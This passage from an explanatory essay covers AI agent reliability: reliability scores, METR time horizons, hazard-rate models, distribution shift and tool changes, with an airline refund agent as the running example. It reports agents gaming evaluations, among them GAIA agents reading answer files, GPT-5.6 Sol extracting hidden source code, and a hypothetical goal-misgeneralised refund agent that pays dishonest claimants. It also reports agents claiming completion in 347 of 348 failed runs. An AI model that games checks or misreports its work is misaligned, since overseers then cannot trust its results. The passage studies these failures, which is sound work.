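The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. On GAIA, the score rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while accuracy rose from 13% to 79%. On τ-bench, the score rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, while accuracy rose from about 21% to 80%. Princeton concludes that reliability lags behind accuracy and says the models released since January 2026 fit the same trend.

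This comparison makes the difference look larger than it is, because reliability scores started higher than accuracy scores. Claude 3 Haiku failed at nearly everything and still scored about 0.7 for reliability, since it failed consistently and had little accuracy to lose when conditions changed. On τ-bench, the gap between the overall reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by almost two thirds, from 0.30 to 0.11, while the failure rate fell by about three quarters. The difference is clearer on GAIA, where the reliability gap roughly halved and the failure rate again fell by about three quarters.

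The average also hides the results that matter most for a particular job. Outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of the overall score, the same as consistency in an agent's use of time and computing, although a passenger filing a claim has no reason to care whether the agent uses the same amount of computing on every claim. The individual scores are better evidence than the total. They show real progress in calibration and in following rules, but much less in consistency and discrimination.

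### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. In their view, high capability ensures reliability only near perfect accuracy, where an agent could also be perfectly calibrated just by always reporting certainty.

If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency score cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². A high success rate therefore guarantees a high consistency score only when it is close to 100%.

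| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent with 99% accuracy must also be consistent, and at 95% this is still mostly true. At 80%, roughly where the best agents in this study stand, accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. GPT-5.5 solved 63% of GAIA tasks and the model that appears to be Claude Opus 4.5 solved 69%, but their consistency scores were 0.60 and 0.84.

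The researchers also expect agents to stay far from perfect because people keep designing harder benchmarks. This reply is weaker because harder benchmarks don't make existing jobs harder. On a narrow job such as handling an airline's refunds, an agent might well become accurate enough to be consistent as well.

Near-perfect accuracy would not ensure robustness in the same way. An agent could answer every request correctly in its standard wording and still fail when passengers word their requests differently, because the success rate covers only the cases tested. The objection is therefore strongest for an agent with near-perfect accuracy on tasks that include the variations it will meet in use.

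### How far to trust the results

The study's main weakness is its narrow coverage. Its two benchmarks provide little evidence about medical or legal work, and 26 airline tasks are too few to separate models that differ by one or two tasks. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. A company that builds its own agent will add retries, checks and points where a person steps in, any of which could change the scores.

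A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview objected that equal weights make little sense when breaking a rule is far more serious than having uneven computing costs. The reviewer also questioned using one language model to judge how much harm another has done, since nobody had established the judge's reliability. Both criticisms apply mainly to the summary scores and the severity ratings. The accuracy and outcome consistency figures don't depend on GPT-4o's judgement, because both benchmarks check results against fixed answers.

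While auditing the GAIA scaffold, Princeton researchers found that agents could read the correct answers in a file stored alongside the task, recognise the benchmark from file names, and look up copies of the answers online. They prevented all three in the final version of the study. Wrong answer keys also distort the results, because an agent that solves a task and says so is marked wrong and looks overconfident. Calibration scores on τ-bench improved noticeably once the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

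The preprint also contained an error in its formula for outcome consistency. The formula scored every task with mixed results as 0, so an agent that succeeded on four attempts out of five scored no better than one that succeeded on three. The published paper and the website use a corrected formula, which gives 0.36 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second. Outcome consistency figures quoted from the preprint make agents look less consistent than they were.

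The results also stop at May 2026. Princeton had not tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final version, and a newer model could be more consistent than any in the tables. An airline choosing an agent would do better to run its own past refund requests through the agent several times, which costs little and tests the model and scaffold the airline will use.

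## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

Most useful jobs take an agent many steps, and it can go wrong at any of them. If the agent has to get all n steps right, and gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened before, it completes the job with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore completes a ten-step refund about 90% of the time, and a 100-step job, such as rebooking a large tour group, about 37% of the time.

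| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To succeed as often on a job ten times as long, the agent has to fail about a tenth as often at each step. If an unnoticed failure costs $1,000, the agent must succeed on 99.5% of jobs before the airline can remove its clerk. To meet that threshold, it can fail at about one step in 2,000 on ten-step refunds, and about one in 20,000 on 100-step jobs.

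In real jobs, some steps are harder than others, and an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Researchers therefore have to measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for agents

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit, which defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Unlike a count of the agent's actions, this measure isn't affected by the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

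In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates success to the logarithm of the time each task takes people. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80% success. Both horizons measure human time rather than agent time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

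The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant, so that an agent an hour into a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was at the start. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

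S(t) = ½^(t/h).

An agent's success rate halves each time a task gets longer by the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The decline is exponential, like radioactive decay. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Likewise, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

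The formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to METR's estimate given the noise in the data.

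Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He took the model's fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would predict about 0.4% success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, though Ord noted that METR's graph combined people of different ability, which could produce the same curve.

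### Hazard that seems to decline

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change over the course of a task. It adds one parameter, k:

S(t) = ½^((t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He noted that an extra parameter always improves the fit, but he was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model.

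Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The agents' value barely changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, which stretches the curve without changing its shape.

With a lower k, an agent succeeds more often on long tasks than constant hazard predicts, and less often on short ones. For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks, where constant hazard predicts 6%. But it would fail on about 6% of one-minute tasks, where constant hazard predicts 1%. Unsupervised work usually needs a very low failure rate, so the extra failures on short tasks matter more to the airline than the extra successes on long ones.

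### An example with Claude Mythos Preview

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. A Weibull curve needs a k of about 0.69 to match METR's 80% figure. The table shows the success rates that these two curves, and a logistic curve of the kind METR fits, predict at other task lengths.

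| Task length for a skilled person | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.69 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 14 minutes | 99.0% | 96% | 97% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% | 24% |

A model that completes half of all two-day tasks might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. Its 99% horizon is about 14 minutes under constant hazard, 4 minutes on the logistic curve and 2 minutes on the Weibull curve.

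This calculation uses uncertain figures. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks, and it reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so they are not independent. The result is also very sensitive to the horizons used. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the Weibull curve would be flatter and its 99% horizon would fall to about 40 seconds, so better performance on long tasks would make the model look worse on short ones.

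The same calculation gives a k of 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.67 for GPT-5 (August 2025). The GPT-5 figure uses horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes from METR's report.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. An accurate estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin it. If a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, for example, no agent can score above 99%. The curves can differ even more when researchers fit them to all the data instead of two points. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, though both fit the data about equally well. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

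### Do agents become safer as they go on?

A k below 1 seems to suggest that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it is well into a task, but METR's curve can't establish this because it is based on comparing different tasks, not on following one task from beginning to end.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of failure per hour, and the other half are hard, with a 50% chance per hour. The agent succeeds on 74% of one-hour tasks, 49% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The chance of failure per hour is constant within each task, but these averages make it seem to fall from 26% in the first hour to under 4% an hour between the fourth and the eighth, because nearly all the successes at eight hours come from the easy tasks.

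METR's tasks do vary this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would succeed on all six runs of a task only about 1.6% of the time.

Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) worked out the mathematics in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce a logistic curve like METR's whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, it is about a fifth. Tasks in which the hazard rises could also produce the same curve, so no amount of this kind of data can show that the hazard falls.

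Repeated runs of the same tasks provide a better test. If the hazard within each task is constant, four straight successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a four-hour task with the same hazard, because both require getting through four hours at that hazard. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of four straight successes should therefore be a quarter of its single-run 50% horizon. It should be less than a quarter if the hazard falls during a task, because four fresh starts are then riskier than one long run, and more than a quarter if the hazard rises.

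Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the ratio averaged a little over 40%, suggesting a rising hazard. Zhao's own estimates, from pairs of runs, mostly suggest the same. None of the main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard in any model. In the older version of METR's data, the results for all five leading models were inconsistent with a hazard that is constant or falling on average. In the newer version, this was true of three of the five leading models for which Zhao could compare runs from separate batches.

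The evidence for a rising hazard is still weak. In the newer data, it disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with real people. Inferring a rising hazard also requires assuming that long tasks contain the same mix of straightforward and tricky ones as short tasks do. And a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it, in which case the agent needn't get worse as it works. Zhao's test can't distinguish these explanations; that would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

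### Varying the number of steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran such experiments with nine models on four kinds of task, each in several lengths, for a total of 10,664 recorded runs. In one kind of task, the agent had to track account balances through a series of transactions. In another, it had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next one.

A constant chance of failure per step described the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet Mittal also argues that this chance rises during a run, because accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This doesn't follow, because the later average includes runs that had already gone wrong. An agent with a constant 1% chance of a first error at each step, which gets everything wrong after that error, would average about 85% accuracy in the first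 third of 99-step runs and 44% in the last.

Results from the hidden chain are better evidence for Mittal's conclusion.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If Qwen2.5-72B had the same chance of failing at each link, its 87% success rate at eight links would imply about 76% at sixteen, but its actual rate was only 13%. The success rates are all multiples of a fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts at each length, but this drop is far too large to be chance. The models are old or small by late-2026 standards, and following an artificial chain is very different from handling refunds.

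This result is compatible with the apparently declining hazard in METR's data, because Mittal lengthened one kind of task while METR compares many kinds. Even if agents become more likely to fail the longer they work on each task, the average success rate across tasks could still fall slowly because some tasks are much easier than others.

Mittal also tested whether the amount of text caused the decline, since language models often miss information in long inputs. Success fell faster with task length when the agent received a shortened history. Putting all the operations into a single message lowered success but left the rate of decline about the same. The number of dependent steps therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text, at least in these tasks. A company that trims an agent's history to save money may be removing information that the agent needs.

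*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) is a larger study, covering ten openly available models, 396 tasks and 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The paper concludes that success falls faster than it would if steps failed independently, but its main examples are two weaker models, and its results don't support the general claim. It treats tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as having about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. If every step had the same independent chance of failure (a constant hazard), the success rate on these longer tasks would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than that.

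Success fell much more slowly as human task time increased than a constant hazard rate would predict. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest. A two-hour task is at least 24 times as long as a five-minute one, so a constant hazard rate would predict 17% success or less on the longest tasks.

One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues found that some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document work. A decay rate measured on software tasks therefore can't be applied to other work, such as handling airline refunds.

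Longer tasks may simply be harder, even when researchers measure length in steps instead of hours. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Success was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks of each kind than on the shortest, but *InteractiveWorld* cautions that this doesn't prove length causes the failures.

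### Recovering from mistakes

Errors compound only if they go uncorrected. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them. Its effective failure rate falls to 0.1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Better recovery can therefore lengthen an agent's horizon as much as making fewer mistakes can.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth so far mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

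Other studies found much weaker recovery. In Mittal's experiments, the first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recovered from it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes agents that lose track of their goal, reread the same files and repeat tool calls that have already failed. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad that stayed in view throughout the task, but on long tasks it improved none of the ten models' results and made six worse. They suggest that keeping notes used up steps and space.

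Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. A programmer's agent can run the code, see an error message and try again. An agent that keeps account balances in its own text gets no error message when a balance is wrong, so it carries the mistake forward. Refund work probably contains both kinds of error. A rejected payment is obvious, but a refund calculated under the wrong fare rule goes through like any other.

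Splitting a long job into short pieces helps because each piece can be checked and repeated if it fails. This depends on being able to recognise a correct result, as does voting among several models. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting, but their formula uses the success rate of a single piece as the rate for the whole job. Without checks and repeats, a job made of five pieces that each succeed 93% of the time succeeds only about 70% of the time.

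### How quickly horizons are growing

Results on long tasks go out of date quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025.

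METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

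If progress lowers the hazard by the same factor throughout a task, horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. The 99% horizon then reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. Under constant hazard, this delay is about six doublings, which Ord put at roughly four years when horizons doubled every seven months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it is about 22 months, or 32 months with a Weibull curve and a k of 0.69. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 12 months under constant hazard, or 17 with the Weibull curve. This is a version of Karpathy's march of nines, in which each nine takes equal time. These estimates hold only if the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

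The individual estimates are rough. According to Lee, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that it couldn't do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also show that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

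The trend also comes mostly from work that software can check. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on them. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A more important limitation for delegation may be that METR's tasks leave room to recover from mistakes. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself describes most of its original tasks as "unpunishing". An agent that breaks a program halfway through such a task can often repair it and still pass, but an agent that sends a refund to the wrong account may not get the money back.

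## What happens when conditions differ from training and testing?

A success rate measures how well an agent performs under the conditions of the test. If an airline tests its refund agent on last year's requests, the result applies to last year's passengers, fare rules and booking software. Any of these can change after the agent starts work, and the airline will notice some changes much sooner than others.

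| What changes | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| The requests | A passenger sends a photo of a handwritten letter, but every test request was typed |
| The rules | The airline starts paying refunds after a three-hour delay instead of four |
| The combination of familiar details | One passenger in a group used points for an upgrade, and the airline cancelled only the second of three flights |
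| The tools | An update to the booking software renames a field |

Unfamiliar requests are the easiest to spot, because software can compare incoming messages with those in the test and pass the odd ones to a clerk. Monitoring the messages won't reveal a changed rule, because the same requests keep arriving. If a rule change in June means that a claim previously refused should now be paid, an agent that learned the old rule from past cases will keep refusing it. In statistical terms, if x is a request and y is the correct decision, unfamiliar requests change P(x), the frequency of each kind of request, while a new rule changes P(y|x), the correct decision for a given request.

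Rare combinations are hard to test because there are so many of them. If requests differ in 20 yes-or-no details, there are over a million possible combinations, more than an airline that gets half a million requests a year could see in that year. Unusual events on the road cause the same difficulty for driverless cars. An agent may still handle a new combination correctly if it has learned how the details interact, but testing only common cases can't establish this.

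The owners of tools and web pages update them, usually without considering agents. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a screen, simulates some of the effects, such as low-contrast text and transparent overlays that intercept clicks.

### Why a good test score can mislead

A model can score well by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. Pneumonia was more common at some of the original hospitals than at others, and the program had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for example by a metal token visible on the scans, which was enough for a fairly good guess. The original test didn't expose this because its scans came from the same hospitals as the training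 scans.

A refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose clerks used to ask for a doctor's letter only after deciding that a medical claim was valid. In the old records, nearly every claim with a letter ends in a refund. A model trained on these records could learn to pay whenever there is a letter, which is easier than learning the medical rules. It would do very well on a test drawn from the same records. But if the airline changes its web form to ask every claimant for a letter, the model will pay nearly all of them.

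Chance can determine whether a model picks up a bad cue. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on pixelated or otherwise degraded ones. This is an example of underspecification, in which many different rules fit the training and test data equally well and nothing in the data determines which one a model learns.

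One of their examples comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each case infects per day and D is the number of days a case stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.45 and D is 4. The two diseases look the same in early case counts, but in a simple model without countermeasures, about 94% of people eventually catch the first and about 73% catch the second.

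An airline is in a similar position when it chooses between two agents that both handle 99% of test requests, or when its supplier replaces a model with a new version that scores the same. To tell them apart, the airline needs test cases where the possible rules give different answers, such as claims with a doctor's letter but no valid reason. D'Amour and colleagues mostly studied models built for a single task, so their results don't show how much today's language models vary in this way.

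### The right skills and the wrong goal

Underspecification can also affect what an agent tries to achieve. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During training, they earned the reward by reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the monsters and cleared the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

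In training, getting the coin and going to the far right had earned the same reward, so training did not favour getting the coin over going right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its developers didn't intend. The failure became much rarer when they placed the coin in a random position in as few as 2% of the training levels.

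Suppose developers reward a refund agent whenever a simulated passenger declares the case resolved, and every simulated passenger has a valid claim. An agent that learns to pay valid claims then earns the same reward as one that learns to satisfy whoever is writing. When a dishonest claimant writes in, the second agent might look up the booking, work out the fare and pay without any technical fault. The airline would have been better off if the agent had lost its skills and stopped. In the earlier example, stopping would cost the airline at most $20, whereas an unnoticed wrong payment costs $1,000.

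The CoinRun agents were small networks trained only on a game, and "goal" describes what they ended up doing. With language models, developers can also specify what they want by giving instructions in words. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in agents built on language models.

### Altered maths problems

In 2024 the best-known evidence that language models relied on familiar patterns came from school arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), a paper from Apple, turned 100 word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, which suggested that they had partly memorised the originals. Another test added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted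 the five kiwis. The worst-affected model lost about 65% of its accuracy, and OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the strongest, lost about 17 percentage points.

The evidence for memorisation was weaker than it first appeared. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and the altered problems. The score of a model with a true success rate of 95% would vary by about two percentage points between sets of 100 questions by chance alone. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Ivanova et al., 2025) argued that chance could account for many of the reported differences, and that some of the altered problems used larger numbers and so needed harder arithmetic.

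Critics also objected to the irrelevant remarks, because people expect every detail in a school problem to matter. This is a fair objection to using the test to measure reasoning. But passengers often include irrelevant details in their messages, and an agent that acts on those details is unreliable, no matter why it does so.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Such a model is very unlikely to struggle with new numbers in a school problem, but changes in wording could still affect it. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, rewording the instructions reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by about a seventh.

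### Unfamiliar games

A stronger test of novelty is to give a model a task with no description. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the design of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released for this purpose in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which the player changes by pressing a few keys or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the aim. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. People solved every game without preparation.

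The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a completed level earns (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1, where h is the number of actions a person needed and a is the number the agent needed. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore earns 25%. The organisers planned to stop agents at five times the human count, at which point a completed level would still earn 4%. An agent with a total score below 1% therefore completed almost nothing beyond the easiest levels.

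Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the benchmark's release, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, or "harness", and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

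| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it becomes too long. Astra did better on this harness with no reasoning effort than on the standard one at maximum effort. The games are equally unfamiliar on both, so novelty can't explain the gap.

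OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

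François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts settings of this kind if they are available to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the games themselves, and an earlier test illustrates why. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

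The standard harness is still the better basis for comparing models. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. An airline, however, would want to test the model with the memory settings it will use.

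Some of the overall rise may come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because developers could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train models on the solutions. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. A single game is weak evidence, but ordinary tests miss rare combinations of this kind.

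Astra's notes record the rules of each game and its plans in a compact notation, which suggests that it works out new rules as it plays, whether or not it learned how through practice. With OpenAI's memory management, it also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The rise is therefore good evidence that models have become much better at learning simple, unfamiliar rules by trial and error. It is weaker evidence about unsupervised work, because the games always respond to an action in the same way. A wrong move in a game also loses only a few points, while a refund agent can't make a payment just to find out what happens.

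### Tools that change after testing

An agent starts an ARC-AGI-3 game with no earlier experience of it, but at work it is more likely to meet a familiar tool that someone has changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the version histories of 515 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. Each server provides a group of tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified about a third of the original tools and withdrawn more than a fifth.

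To test the effect of such changes, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 alter the tools on 123 servers over five rounds, for example by adding a tool or rewriting a description. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with both the original and the altered tools. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, graded how well they completed each task from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes |
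|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 lost about 14% of their scores, but Opus 4.6 lost only 5%, and Gemma 4 held steady at a lower level. Adding tools lowered scores the most, while removing them made little difference. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* that irrelevant extra tools also hurt one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, more than edited descriptions did. Models in *Δτ-Bench* (2026) also had difficulty distinguishing currently working tools from unavailable or overlapping ones. An airline that gives its refund agent access to every new tool may therefore make it less reliable.

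The MCPEvol-Bench results are weaker evidence that agents fail to adapt. The agents had never used the original tools, so old habits can't explain the lower scores. DeepSeek-Chat also wrote the tasks for the original tools, and the researchers discarded any that couldn't be solved with them. Liu and colleagues also checked their results by comparing current versions of real servers with older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones. They take this as confirmation that updates cause problems, but here the models did better with the updated tools. Both results fit the simpler explanation that the tasks suited the versions DeepSeek-Chat wrote them for.

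In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether agents keep old habits after a program changes. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Agents completed a task in one version and then received a similar task, sometimes after being switched to the other version without notice. In one example, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that still filled in "attendees" received a normal confirmation, but the calendar stored the event without participants.

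When the documentation was complete, agents with no earlier task succeeded 88–100% of the time, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 26–49% of the time. The highest rate, 49%, was for cases in which the tool description the agent could see already listed the new field or value. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

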